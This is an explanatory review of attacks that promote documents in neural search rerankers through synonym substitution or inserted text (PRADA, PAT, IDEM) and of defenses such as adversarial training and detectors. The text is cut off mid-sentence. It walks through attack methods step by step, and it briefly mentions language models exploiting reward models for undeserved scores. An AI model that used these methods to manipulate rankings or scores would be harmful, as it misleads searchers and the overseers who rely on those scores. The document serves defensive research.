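# Defending neural rerankers against word-substitution promotion attacks

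## How word-substitution attacks work and how defenses are measured

A neural reranker is a model that scores documents against a search query and sorts them by score. In a word-substitution attack, someone replaces a few words of a document with synonyms so that the model ranks it higher than it deserves, while the text still means much the same to a reader. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) set out the attack as a research problem and introduced a method for carrying it out, which later studies have used to test defenses.

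### Two-stage search

Search systems with a reranker work in two stages, because the reranker needs a separate computation for every query-document pair and a collection may hold millions of documents. A faster method first picks a list of candidates, usually 100 to 1,000 documents. In research, this method is mostly BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The reranker then scores the candidates and reorders them. A document that BM25 leaves out never reaches the reranker, so an attacker's document must already be on the candidate list.

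Many rerankers are cross-encoders, which *VerTox* (2026), a study of a newer attack, lists among the designs in wide use. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the 2022 paper, describes how a cross-encoder built on the language model BERT scores a document. The system joins the query and the document into one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between the two parts, and runs the sequence through BERT. A sigmoid function then turns BERT's vector for the opening marker into a relevance score between 0 and 1, written f(q, d) for a query q and a document d. Because BERT processes the query and document together, the effect of each document word on the score can depend on every word of the query.

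A BERT reranker performs much better than BM25 alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, measured both on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the right answer tends to appear nearer the top. BM25 scored 0.187, and a BERT reranker working on BM25's top 100 results scored 0.383.

Authors have good reason to want their documents ranked higher. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, cite click-through rates of 36.4% for the first result of a major search engine, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. Moving from tenth place to first would therefore bring roughly sixteen times as many clicks. Much search engine optimization pursues higher rankings by legitimate means. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to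 Mislead*, describe illegitimate promotion, in which the promoted document carries advertising, political material or misinformation.

### The attack as a formula

Let a document d consist of M words, w₁ to w_M. Every word w has a synonym set S_w, which holds the words that the attacker may put in its place and also w itself. The attacker may change at most a share ε of the words. All the documents within the attacker's reach then form the set

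B(d, ε) = { d′ : ‖d′ − d‖₀ / M ≤ ε }

where ‖d′ − d‖₀ is the number of positions at which the two texts differ, and each new word comes from the synonym set of the word it replaces. The attacker looks for a d′ in this set such that

f(q, d′) > f(q, d).

This is the notation of Liu and colleagues. The paper on certified robustness uses the same definition with the letter δ for the share.

The altered document has exactly as many words as the original, so the definition excludes inserting or deleting words. The query does not change. A document moves up only when its score passes that of the document above it, so a higher score does not guarantee a higher rank. In *PRADA*, Wu and colleagues therefore state the aim as a better rank, and they also require the new text to stay close to the original on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

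The *PRADA* experiments allowed up to 20 word replacements per passage, which is about a third of the average 58-word passage in the test collection. If each word had just four synonyms, there would be about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to make exactly 20 replacements in a passage of that length. That is too many to try, so an attacker needs a shortcut to find a good one, and a defender who wants to show that none of them works needs a proof.

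Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the reranker. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how any change affects the score. Attackers without the parameters may see the relevance scores or only the order of the results. PRADA assumes that the attacker sees only the order, as is usual for someone outside a commercial search engine.

### How PRADA finds its substitutions

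The attacker first trains a surrogate model to imitate the hidden reranker. The attacker sends queries to the search engine and records the 100 ranked documents returned for each. The attacker then labels the top document relevant and the other 99 irrelevant, regardless of their actual relevance, and trains an ordinary BERT model on those labels. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues found that the surrogate scored close to the target on passages, at 0.331 versus 0.344 on the same 0-to-1 scale as above.

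The surrogate then shows which words matter. The attacker defines a loss that is large as long as the document trails its competitors,

L(q, d′) = Σⱼ max(0, β − f_s(q, d′) + f_s(q, dⱼ)),

where f_s is the surrogate's score, the sum runs over the other documents dⱼ in the ranked list, and β is a margin, usually 1. The model represents each token of the document (a word or a piece of one) as a vector. The gradient of L with respect to that vector measures how strongly a small change to the token would affect the loss. The attacker ranks the tokens by the squared length of this gradient and keeps the top 20 for a passage or the top 50 for a longer document.

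In the last step, the attacker replaces the chosen words. The attacker first shifts the vectors of the chosen tokens with a few gradient steps to lower the loss. The shifted vectors do not correspond to real words, so for each one the attacker picks the synonym with the nearest vector. The synonyms come from a published set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms close together and push other words apart. The attacker puts the synonym into the document, submits the document to the real search engine and checks its new rank. If the rank has improved, the attacker keeps the synonym. Otherwise, the attacker restores the original word and moves to the next word on the list.

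Much of PRADA's strength seems to come from its final step, which tries synonyms and checks them against the live system's ranking. When Wu and colleagues changed only how the method chose which words to replace, picking them at random, the share of passages that moved up in the ranking fell from 91.4% to 87.1%. When they instead dropped the final step and replaced every important word with the word nearest to its shifted vector, the share fell to 47.8%.

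In one example from the paper, a page about Japan's system of government ranked 60th for the odd query "government does do". PRADA changed "today" to "currently", "useful" to "helpful", "type" to "types" and "canada" to "canadian", along with a few other words, and the page rose to 35th. Some of the swaps damage the grammar ("did japan has"), and none of them makes the page a better answer.

### How exposed undefended rerankers are

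Nearly all of this research uses MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and web texts. Its passage set holds 8.84 million passages, and its document set holds 3.21 million whole pages with an average of 1,129 words. Most queries have a single document marked as relevant. The 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC DL) provide smaller sets of 43 and 54 queries, which researchers run against the MS MARCO passages. Bigdeli and colleagues still used these sets in May 2026 to test attacks that insert whole sentences written by a language model.

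To test *PRADA*, Wu and colleagues drew 200 queries from each of the two MS MARCO sets. For each query they attacked nine texts, one from each band of ten ranks between 11 and 100. They left out the top ten, which had little to gain. PRADA promoted 96.7% of the documents and 91.4% of the passages. It stayed well under its cap on word changes because it undoes every swap that fails to help. On average it changed 4.0% of the words in a document and 7.8% of those in a passage, which would be four or five words in a passage of average length. Among documents, success was lowest for those starting at ranks 11 to 20, at 84.5%, and it dipped again at the bottom of the list, to 87.5%, perhaps because those documents had too little to do with the query.

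An older attack, which overwrites a stretch of text with repeated query words, succeeds about as often, promoting 93.1% of documents and 99.5% of passages. A conventional spam filter at its strictest setting flagged 99.4% of the documents altered this way, but only 19.2% of those altered by PRADA. Synonym attacks need their own defenses because older filters miss most of them.

Hiding the model's internals gives little protection. When Wu and colleagues repeated the attack in the journal version with full access to the reranker, success on passages rose only from 91.4% to 94.4%, with 10.2% of the words changed. Using a surrogate unlike the target hardly weakened the attack either. Attacks built with a BERT surrogate promoted about 96% of documents on each of Conv-KNRM and Duet, two older neural rankers with designs quite different from BERT's.

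Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, asked how small an edit can be and still work. Their attack uses one word, the "query center", which is the vocabulary word whose vector is nearest to the average of the query's word vectors. Two variants insert this word into the document. One puts it at the beginning. The other uses the model's gradients to shortlist 20 positions, tries each and keeps the one that gives the highest score. A third variant replaces the document word most similar to the query center with the query center itself. For comparison, the study ran PRADA with full access to the reranker, so it needed no surrogate. The table gives the results for the 2019 queries on a BERT reranker and on monoT5, a reranker built on the language model T5.

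| Attack | Kind of edit | Tokens changed (BERT) | Success on BERT | Average places gained (BERT) | Success on monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | several substitutions | 12.3% | 96.7% | 17.8 | 69.8% |
| Query center at the best position | one insertion | 1.5% | 91.0% | 13.0 | 65.2% |
| Query center at the start | one insertion | 1.0% | 56.6% | 8.2 | 57.5% |
| Query center in place of a similar word | one substitution | 0.8% | 38.1% | 4.6 | 53.8% |

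The headline result, 91.0% success with a single word, comes from inserting a word, so it is weak evidence of what one substitution can achieve, and a defense designed for substitutions may not stop it. The single substitution succeeded in 38.1% of cases on BERT, and in 30.9% on the 2020 queries. Even this variant fits the formal definition only loosely, because it selects the most similar word in the document, however low the similarity. PRADA had to change about one token in eight to promote nearly every document by substitution alone.

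The monoT5 column is a reason to be cautious about figures from a single model. PRADA's success rate on monoT5 was 69.8% for the 2019 queries and 59.6% for the 2020 queries, far below its rate on BERT. The exact values are rough because there were only 43 and 54 queries, but the gap is wide and appears in both years. Most published tests of defenses use BERT, which may be an easier target than some other rerankers.

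### Scoring an attack and a defense

An invented example shows how the usual measures behave. Two queries have 100 candidate documents each. In each list, only one document is relevant, and an attacker leaves it unchanged but alters two others.

| Query | Document | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | relevant | 2 | 3 |
| A | attacked | 12 | 1 |
| A | attacked | 90 | 89 |
| B | relevant | 10 | 11 |
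| B | attacked | 15 | 6 |
| B | attacked | 40 | 40 |

The scores above for BM25, BERT and the surrogate are values of **MRR@10**, the mean reciprocal rank. For each query, MRR@10 takes 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if no relevant document is in the top ten, then averages these values over the queries. On the clean lists, query A contributes 1/2 and query B contributes 1/10, for a mean of 0.30. On the attacked lists, A contributes 1/3 and B contributes 0 because its relevant document has dropped from tenth place to eleventh, so the mean falls to 0.17. A study of a defense reports both values. Comparing the clean MRR@10 with that of a reranker with standard training (training on relevance labels alone) shows how much the defense lowers ranking quality when there is no attack. The attacked MRR@10 measures ranking quality under attack.

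**Attack success rate** is the share of attacked documents that rank higher than their originals did. Three of the four attacked documents in the example moved up, so the rate is 75%. The move from rank 90 to 89, which hardly any user would notice, counts as much as the move from 12 to 1.

**Location square deviation** measures how much the whole list has shifted. Liu and colleagues describe it as the average deviation between the documents' positions in the two lists and report it as a percentage. They took it from *Reorder and then Parse, Fast and Accurate Discontinuous Constituency Parsing* (Sun, Li and Zhao, 2022), which uses it to compare word orders in sentences. Averaging the squared shifts, as the name suggests, gives 1.34 for list A. The jump from 12 to 1 contributes 121, the eleven documents it pushes down contribute 1 each, and the swap at the bottom contributes 2, for a total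 of 134 over 100 documents. List B comes out at 0.90. These values are not on the percentage scale of the published figures, which are useful mainly for comparing defenses within the same study. The measure also ignores where in the list a shift occurs, so the swap at ranks 89 and 90 counts as much as one at ranks 1 and 2.

The same attack can look much more severe on one measure than on another. Liu and colleagues ran a PRADA-style attack on an undefended BERT reranker with 1,000 MS MARCO queries, altering nine documents in each list. The success rate was 92.1% and the location square deviation was 32.3%, but MRR@10 fell from 0.383 to 0.323, a loss of about a sixth. Most of the promoted documents must have risen without overtaking the relevant one, or the relevant one was already outside the top ten. *One Word is Enough* reports an average gain of 18 places for PRADA, which would move a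 document from rank 60 to rank 42, still outside the top ten.

Results for BM25 suggest that a document can easily count as promoted. In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues used BM25 to rank the documents that PRADA had altered to fool BERT, and 56.4% of them counted as promoted, although the swaps were not aimed at BM25. Altering nine documents at once probably explains part of this, since a document also moves up when another altered document above it loses a query word and drops. A defense that lowers the success rate to 50% or 40% may therefore have removed more of the real danger than it appears to have.

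MRR@10 has the opposite fault, because it registers an attack only when a relevant document drops in rank. If the right answer stays first and an advertisement climbs from rank 70 to rank 2, the score doesn't change even though the attack succeeded. The share of attacked documents that reach the top ten would come closest to measuring what an attacker wants. Bigdeli and colleagues report this figure for their attack, but neither *PRADA* nor the adversarial-training study by Liu and colleagues does.

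### Three kinds of defense

A defender can train the reranker on altered documents so that swapping synonyms no longer changes its rankings much. Another option is to detect altered documents and remove them from the list. This is feasible because, as *VerTox* notes, repeated substitution can harm the grammar enough to be caught by a simple filter on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. A defender can also certify a ranking by proving that no permitted substitution can move a document from below rank K into the top K.

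Researchers evaluate trained rerankers and detectors by testing them against particular attacks. Wu and colleagues, in the paper on certified robustness, argue that a more sophisticated attack may eventually break any defense that rests on such tests. A certificate guarantees robustness against every attack within its formal definition, including those nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover attacks outside that definition, such as inserting a single word.

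## Adversarial training that keeps the ranking stable

In adversarial training, a developer alters some training documents as an attacker would and trains the reranker on them together with clean ones. The same kind of alteration should then have less effect on the reranker's scores. Simple versions worsen the rankings of clean documents. Liu and colleagues designed perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT; AAAI 2024) to avoid that loss. In their experiment with a BERT reranker, PIAT more than halved the attack success rate, and the clean rankings improved slightly.

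### Random synonyms and plain adversarial training

The method that needs the least computation augments the training data by replacing words with random synonyms. Wu and colleagues borrowed it from text classification research as a baseline for their paper on certified robustness. For every training document, they randomly drew two new ones from the versions an attacker could produce by substituting words, and gave each the relevance label of its original. They trained on the enlarged collection with an ordinary hinge loss, which is zero only when the relevant document outscores the irrelevant one by at least a set margin.

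Training on random synonym swaps prepares a reranker poorly for an attack. An attacker searches for the few swaps that raise the score most, and two random draws from a set that may hold 10²⁷ documents will almost never contain them. The method also lowers effectiveness on unmodified documents, probably because it weakens the evidence the reranker learns from. Some synonyms don't fit their sentence. Others replace a word that also appears in the query, which teaches the reranker to give less weight to words shared by the query and document, even though these are good evidence of relevance in ordinary search.

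Plain adversarial training uses real attacks in place of random draws. The developer runs an attack such as PRADA on the training documents and trains the reranker to give the altered versions the labels of their originals. In its ideal form the method minimizes the loss under the worst permitted alteration,

min over f of E[ max over d′ in B(d, ε) of loss(f(q, d′), y) ],

where y is the relevance label and E is the average over the training data. An actual attack only approximates the inner maximum.

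These examples are far more informative than random ones, but they conflict with the clean data. An attacked document is usually irrelevant but now contains the words the reranker took as the strongest signs of relevance. Because the document is labeled irrelevant, training reduces the weight of those words, many of which are real signs of relevance in other documents. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training lowered a BERT reranker's MRR@10 on clean data from 0.3831 to 0.3743.

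Adversarial training is also slow. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they thought searching for an attack at every training step would take too long.

### Natural error and boundary error

PIAT's theory adapts an analysis of classifiers from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, a method that became a standard defense for image classifiers. In the simplest case, the classifier scores each input and uses the sign of the score to choose between two classes. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the dividing line for a permitted change to carry them across. Their sum is the robust error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the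 worst permitted change.

A low natural error and a low robust error can be incompatible. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates from one strip of width ε to the next. An attacker may shift any input by up to ε, which is enough to push it into a neighboring strip. A classifier that follows the strips therefore has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural and robust error of 50%, because no attack can change its answer. Training for robustness alone would therefore favor the useless classifier.

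Liu and colleagues carry this analysis over to ranked lists. Let π_f(q, d) be the rank at which reranker f places document d for query q, and let π*(q, d) be the document's correct rank. The natural ranking error is the chance that the clean rank is wrong:

R_nat(f) = Pr[ π_f(q, d) ≠ π*(q, d) ].

The boundary ranking error is the chance that the clean rank is right but some permitted alteration makes it wrong:

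R_bdy(f) = Pr[ π_f(q, d) = π*(q, d), and π_f(q, d′) ≠ π*(q, d) for some d′ in B(d, ε) ].

Here π_f(q, d′) is the rank of the altered document when it replaces d in the list. The robust ranking error is the sum R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f). No document counts toward both terms, and together they cover every document that the reranker misplaces or that an attacker can make it misplace.

The theorem then bounds the boundary error by the chance that some permitted alteration changes the document's rank at all:

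R_bdy(f) ≤ Pr[ π_f(q, d′) ≠ π_f(q, d) for some d′ in B(d, ε) ].

If a document counts toward the boundary error, its clean rank is correct and some alteration makes it incorrect, so that alteration has changed the rank. The right-hand side, the probability that some alteration changes a document's rank, includes all such documents and possibly others. The smaller this probability is, the more perturbation-invariant the reranker. The bound does not involve the correct rank, so a developer can work to lower it without relevance labels.

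An error measure based only on exact rank treats a jump to first place the same as a gain of one place, as the attack success rate does. It also counts a fall as much as a rise, although no attacker wants a fall. Finally, it requires a correct rank for every document, but MS MARCO's labels do not specify the order of the unmarked documents.

The definition would also miss most of the harm an attacker can do. Suppose a spam page belongs at rank 95 and the reranker puts it at rank 80. The page already counts as a natural error, so if an attack lifts it to rank 2, neither the boundary error nor the robust error increases. Such cases are common because rerankers seldom put a document at exactly its correct rank in a list of 100. The upper bound counts this harm because it includes every document whose rank an alteration can change, wherever the document started. A low upper bound is therefore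 more useful to a search engine than a low boundary error.

### The training loss

Ranks change in jumps, so the bound gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Liu and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss and add this to the ordinary one:

L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv.

L_nat is the usual ranking loss on clean documents and their labels. L_adv compares the reranker's scores for an attacked list with its own scores for the clean list.

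The comparison with the model's own clean output also comes from TRADES, and it is the main difference from plain adversarial training. If the reranker places an irrelevant document at rank 40, plain adversarial training pushes the attacked version's score toward the label "irrelevant", whereas PIAT only pushes the attacked version back toward rank 40. Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Plain adversarial training classified 87.3% of clean images and 47.0% of attacked ones correctly. TRADES with equal weights on its two terms did better on both, with 88.6% and 49.1%. With six times the weight on the robustness term, it classified 84.9% and 56.6% correctly.

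Zhang and colleagues also point out that the robustness term can use unlabeled data. A search engine could therefore train on logged queries whose results nobody has judged.

Liu and colleagues tried three versions of L_adv, called KL, ListNet and ListMLE. The first two convert a list's scores into probabilities, with pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) for the clean scores and p′ᵢ, computed the same way, for the attacked ones. **KL** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. **ListNet** in its standard form is the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log p′ᵢ. **ListMLE** uses only the order of the clean list. If the documents are drawn one at a time, each with a chance proportional to the exponential of its attacked score, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of drawing them in the clean order.

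In the following example, an attack raises the score of the last of three documents from 0 to 2.5, which puts it first.

| Document | Clean score | Clean share | Attacked score | Attacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.331 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.122 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 2.5 | 0.547 |

With the clean scores, the chance of drawing A first is 0.665, and the chance of then drawing B before C is 0.731, so the clean order has probability 0.486 and a ListMLE loss of 0.72. With the attacked scores, the two chances fall to 0.331 and 0.182, so the probability of the clean order falls to 0.060 and the loss rises to 2.81.

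| Version of L_adv | No attack | After the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ListNet | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| ListMLE | 0.72 | 2.81 | 2.08 |

Liu and colleagues expect KL to penalize a single large jump too lightly, and the arithmetic supports this. KL weights each document by its clean share. Documents A and B lose half their shares and together contribute 0.63. Document C, which the attacker promoted, has a clean share of only 0.09, and its term of −0.16 lowers the sum. In a list of 100, a document near the bottom has a much smaller clean share. If it climbs until it holds half the total share, KL is only about 0.69, almost regardless of how many documents it overtook. ListMLE adds a penalty for every document overtaken, so it penalizes a long climb more than a short one.

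By the same arithmetic, standard ListNet should be no stricter than KL, because the attack raises both by the same amount. They differ by 0.83, the entropy of the clean shares, which the attack does not affect. The two may still produce different rerankers if training also adjusts the clean scores through this term. KL is zero for a reranker that gives every document the same score, much like the classifier that always answers "positive". For three tied documents, ListNet and ListMLE equal 1.10 and 1.79, and both fall as the score gaps between documents widen. Wider gaps make it harder for an attacker to change the order.

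The theorem's guarantee does not apply to any of these three losses. If two documents have nearly equal scores, a tiny score change can swap their order. The swap counts in full toward the bound but adds almost nothing to any of the losses. PIAT therefore does little to discourage small rank changes between closely scored documents, although the attack success rate counts these as fully as large ones.

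### What PIAT achieved

For training, Liu and colleagues generated attacks on 100,000 queries, about a fifth of the half million training queries in the MS MARCO passage set. They used the test described earlier, with 1,000 queries and nine attacked passages for each. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | Attacked MRR@10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
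| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |

Under attack, the standard reranker loses 16% of its MRR@10, the one with plain adversarial training loses 8%, and the PIAT reranker loses 4%. The PIAT reranker under attack is nearly as good as the one with plain adversarial training without an attack.

More than a third of the attacks still succeed. Some of these successes are probably harmless, since the attacks had a 56.4% success rate even against BM25, which they did not target. The small loss in MRR@10 also suggests that few of the promoted passages overtook a right answer near the top. The loss of 0.0164 is equivalent to the right answer slipping from first to second place for about 33 of the 1,000 queries. For the standard reranker, the same calculation gives about 121 queries. An attacker who recomputes the attack against the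 defended model could succeed more often.

Clean effectiveness rises by only 0.0061, equivalent to moving the right answer from outside the top ten to first place for about six queries in 1,000. The gain is still notable because plain adversarial training lowered the score. The robustness term may act as a regularizer. Most queries have only one passage marked relevant, so a large model can easily fit chance details of wording. Penalizing score changes when words are swapped for near-synonyms discourages this without conflicting with the reranker's score for the clean document.

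PIAT's gain on BERT should not be taken as a general property of the method, because results with other models are mixed. TRADES lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the 95.3% that an undefended network achieved. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined dense retrievers, which turn the query and the document into separate vectors and compare them. Of the four training strategies in that study, adversarial training of PIAT's kind gave the best robustness but poor effectiveness. The poor effectiveness may be partly due to the study's design, which held the total amount of training data constant by replacing a quarter or half of the original clean examples with new ones.

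The weight λ balances the two aims. At λ = 1, the loss is the standard training loss. As λ approaches 0, the relevance labels lose their influence, and the reranker may settle on an order that is stable but useless. Zhang and colleagues varied the equivalent weight in TRADES on CIFAR-10. When they raised the weight of the robustness term from a tenth of the accuracy term's weight to five times that weight, accuracy on attacked images rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most of the gain had already appeared at equal weights, which correspond to λ = 0.5 in PIAT, where accuracy was 44.7% on attacked images and 87.0% on clean ones. On the easier task of recognizing handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point across the whole range of weights.

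A developer can also let the balance change during training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* introduces "Pareto training", which updates the weight ω of the robustness loss ℓ_R at every step:

ω ← ω − 0.1 (ℓ_E / ℓ_R − 1/ω₀),

where ℓ_E is the effectiveness loss, ω₀ is the starting weight and ω always stays between 0 and 1. When the effectiveness loss is high relative to the robustness loss, ω falls and training concentrates on effectiveness. For dense retrievers, this gave a better combination of robustness and effectiveness than adversarial training with a fixed mix. It is a natural candidate for rerankers, where the method would apply without change.

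PIAT's main practical drawback is the computation needed to generate the training attacks. PRADA makes up to 20 rank checks per passage, so attacking one passage for each of the 100,000 queries would take up to two million checks. A developer can generate the attacks once, before training, but they then exploit the old reranker's weaknesses and may miss those of the new one. Generating fresh attacks at every step avoids this problem but takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this usually slows the training of image classifiers more than tenfold, although they also cite later algorithms that remove most of the slowdown. Attacks on images are easier to generate because an attacker can change pixel values gradually by following the gradient, whereas a word swap requires a search among separate alternatives.

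### Adversarial training in 2026

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found a way to produce training attacks with less computation and tested how far the protection extends to other attacks. They trained dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. All three score text, so the same attacks and defenses apply to them. The reranker was a cross-encoder built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model much newer than BERT.

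The study generates each training attack in a single step, during training, and adds the penalty

w · max(0, f(q, d′) − f(q, d))²

to the ordinary loss, where w is a weight. The penalty applies only if the alteration raises the score, whereas PIAT's term also reacts when a score falls. Since an attacker gains nothing from a lower score, the one-sided penalty leaves the reranker more freedom.

Tamber and colleagues trained separate rerankers with this penalty on three kinds of alteration:

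- random edits, which insert, delete or swap characters and words
- HotFlip swaps, which use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens
- injections, which insert an unrelated sentence or the query itself (for an inserted query, the penalty applies if an irrelevant passage outscores the relevant one)

Another reranker trained on token vectors shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). A different reranker learned to score paraphrases the same as their originals. The last combined every method except paraphrase training.

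The test was much harsher than PRADA's. For each query in TREC DL 2019 and 2020, Tamber and colleagues took three irrelevant passages and edited them for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidate texts at each step. An attack succeeded only if the passage reached first place. The attack closest to word substitution uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context but need not be synonyms. After 128 such swaps, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine and included the sentence "Trees ultimately kill surface climators by planting coffee into the brain."

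The table shows results for rerankers at medium training strength. For the three editing attacks, it lists the average number of edits after the success rate, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Clean effectiveness is the average NDCG@10 over 12 test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results, taking degrees of relevance into account.

| Training | Clean NDCG@10 | Language-model swaps | HotFlip swaps | Random edits | Inserted query | Inserted sentence |
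|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 93.8% (88) | 97.9% (62) | 94.2% (122) | 3.08% | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 62.1 | 90.7% (115) | 95.2% (106) | 75.6% (270) | 3.05% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 61.5 | 91.4% (111) | 88.3% (178) | 85.2% (202) | 2.96% | 21.8% |
| PGD | 62.2 | 94.9% (91) | 97.6% (76) | 91.1% (168) | 3.29% | 20.1% |
| Injection | 61.9 | 95.9% (83) | 100% (52) | 96.2% (112) | 0.03% | 0.20% |
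| Paraphrases | 62.3 | 94.5% (88) | 98.3% (55) | 95.9% (114) | 2.57% | 21.1% |
| Combined | 62.4 | 92.4% (116) | 94.5% (151) | 80.8% (273) | 0.03% | 0.32% |

Against language-model swaps, the combined training hardly lowered the success rate, but it raised the average number of edits by about a third. Among successful attacks, the average was roughly 60 edits for the standard reranker and 84 for the combined one. Both figures are far above PRADA's limit of 20 replacements, so the success rates can't be compared with PIAT's 36.1%. An attacker who must preserve a passage's meaning would fail much more often, and Tamber and colleagues did not test PRADA's synonym swaps.

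Protection transferred poorly between edits and insertions. Training on injections nearly eliminated successful injections, but it made the reranker slightly easier to fool with every kind of edit. Stronger training on random edits cut their success rate to 30.2%, but language-model swaps still succeeded 88.7% of the time. Inserted sentences succeeded 23.4% of the time, slightly more often than without any defense. A reranker trained only on synonym attacks could therefore remain vulnerable to an inserted word or sentence.

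Training on paraphrases did almost nothing against the editing attacks. Like PIAT, it teaches the reranker to give similar scores to texts with similar meaning, but the paraphrases aren't selected to mislead the model. Random synonym augmentation has the same weakness. PIAT's protection probably comes more from training on alterations found by an attack than from encouraging stable scores in general.

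The clean results agree with PIAT's. The combined training raised average NDCG@10 from 61.5 to 62.4, and no method lowered the average at medium strength. More than half of the combined method's gain comes from two of the 12 test sets, one on climate claims and one on controversial questions. On the two TREC DL sets, which use MS MARCO passages, the score fell by 0.5 points on one and rose by 0.6 on the other. So adversarial training may help a reranker most on material unlike its main training data.

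The combined training of the reranker took about 40 hours on four H100 GPUs. Single-step attacks make this feasible, and the method saves more time by randomly choosing one of the discrete alterations for each passage.

The combined training helped reward models more than rerankers. In reward models with three billion parameters, it cut the success rate of HotFlip swaps from 95.3% to 64.7% and that of random edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. Tamber and colleagues also applied it to reward models with eight billion parameters, then used these to train language models of the same size. Language models trained against a reward model in effect search for answers that earn undeserved scores. A judge model preferred the answers of the language models trained with defended reward models in about 46% of comparisons, and those of counterparts trained with an undefended one in 39% to 43%.

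The measured benefit of a defense also depends heavily on how long the attacker searches. When the attacker tried random edits for up to 128 steps with 64 candidates per step, strong training against such edits reduced the share of passages successfully attacked on a dense retriever from 72.2% to 9.3%. With 512 steps and 256 candidates per step, the same training reduced it only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

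## Detecting and removing altered documents

A detector examines every document on the candidate list and removes those that look altered before the reranker scores the rest. It works with any reranker without changes to the model. However, if it misjudges a relevant document, it deletes that document from the results, which is more harmful than the drop of a few places that a reranker's mistake may cause.

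*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for detectors. The best classifiers detected nearly all documents altered by attacks seen in training, but very few altered by unseen attacks. Three simpler filters damaged the rankings more than the attacks did.

### The benchmark and its attacks

The benchmark uses PRADA and two attacks that insert text instead of replacing it. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAT, which puts a short string of words called a trigger in front of the passage. The attacker builds the trigger word by word, looking for words that raise a surrogate model's score. Two other models steer the search toward triggers that read naturally and plausibly fit beside the passage.

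IDEM, which members of the benchmark team introduced in an earlier paper, *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), inserts a whole sentence into a passage. The attacker gives the language model BART the query, the words "It is known that", a blank and the passage, and BART fills the blank. The attacker collects up to 500 such sentences of at most 12 words and tries each one at the start, at the end and in every gap between sentences. The attacker then keeps the version with the highest weighted sum of the surrogate's relevance score and BERT's estimate of how well the new sentence fits the text around it.

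In an example from the IDEM paper, a passage on carrying babies ranks 88th for the query "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?" The attacks change it as follows.

| Attack | Change to the passage | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | "Carry" becomes "wear", "or" becomes "ord", "warmth" becomes "warm", "bond" becomes "bondage" | 27 |
| PAT | "about 30 year old babies can carry baby carriers back to age" goes in front | 2 |
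| IDEM | "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5." follows the first sentence | 1 |

The insertion attacks are also much stronger on average. In the IDEM paper, Chen and colleagues attacked passages initially ranked 51 to 100, using a surrogate model that closely imitated the target ranker. PRADA moved 3.5% of them into the top ten, PAT 30.6% and IDEM 87.4%. A detector that recognizes only synonym swaps would therefore miss the most harmful attacks.

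To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 training queries from the MS MARCO passage set and split its 6,980 development queries into validation and test halves. The reranker under attack was a cross-encoder built on MiniLM, a small language model. For each query, they picked three passages at random from ranks 51 to 1,000 and altered one with each attack. They kept an altered passage only if the reranker ranked it higher than the original. This left 143,897 altered passages for training, 10,079 for validation and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original.

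### How each detector works

Every detector gives a document a score and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

The spamicity filter, from 2008, looks for documents stuffed with search terms. It relies mainly on TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare in the rest of the collection. The filter gives each document a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold.

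The perplexity filter uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For a document with M tokens, perplexity is

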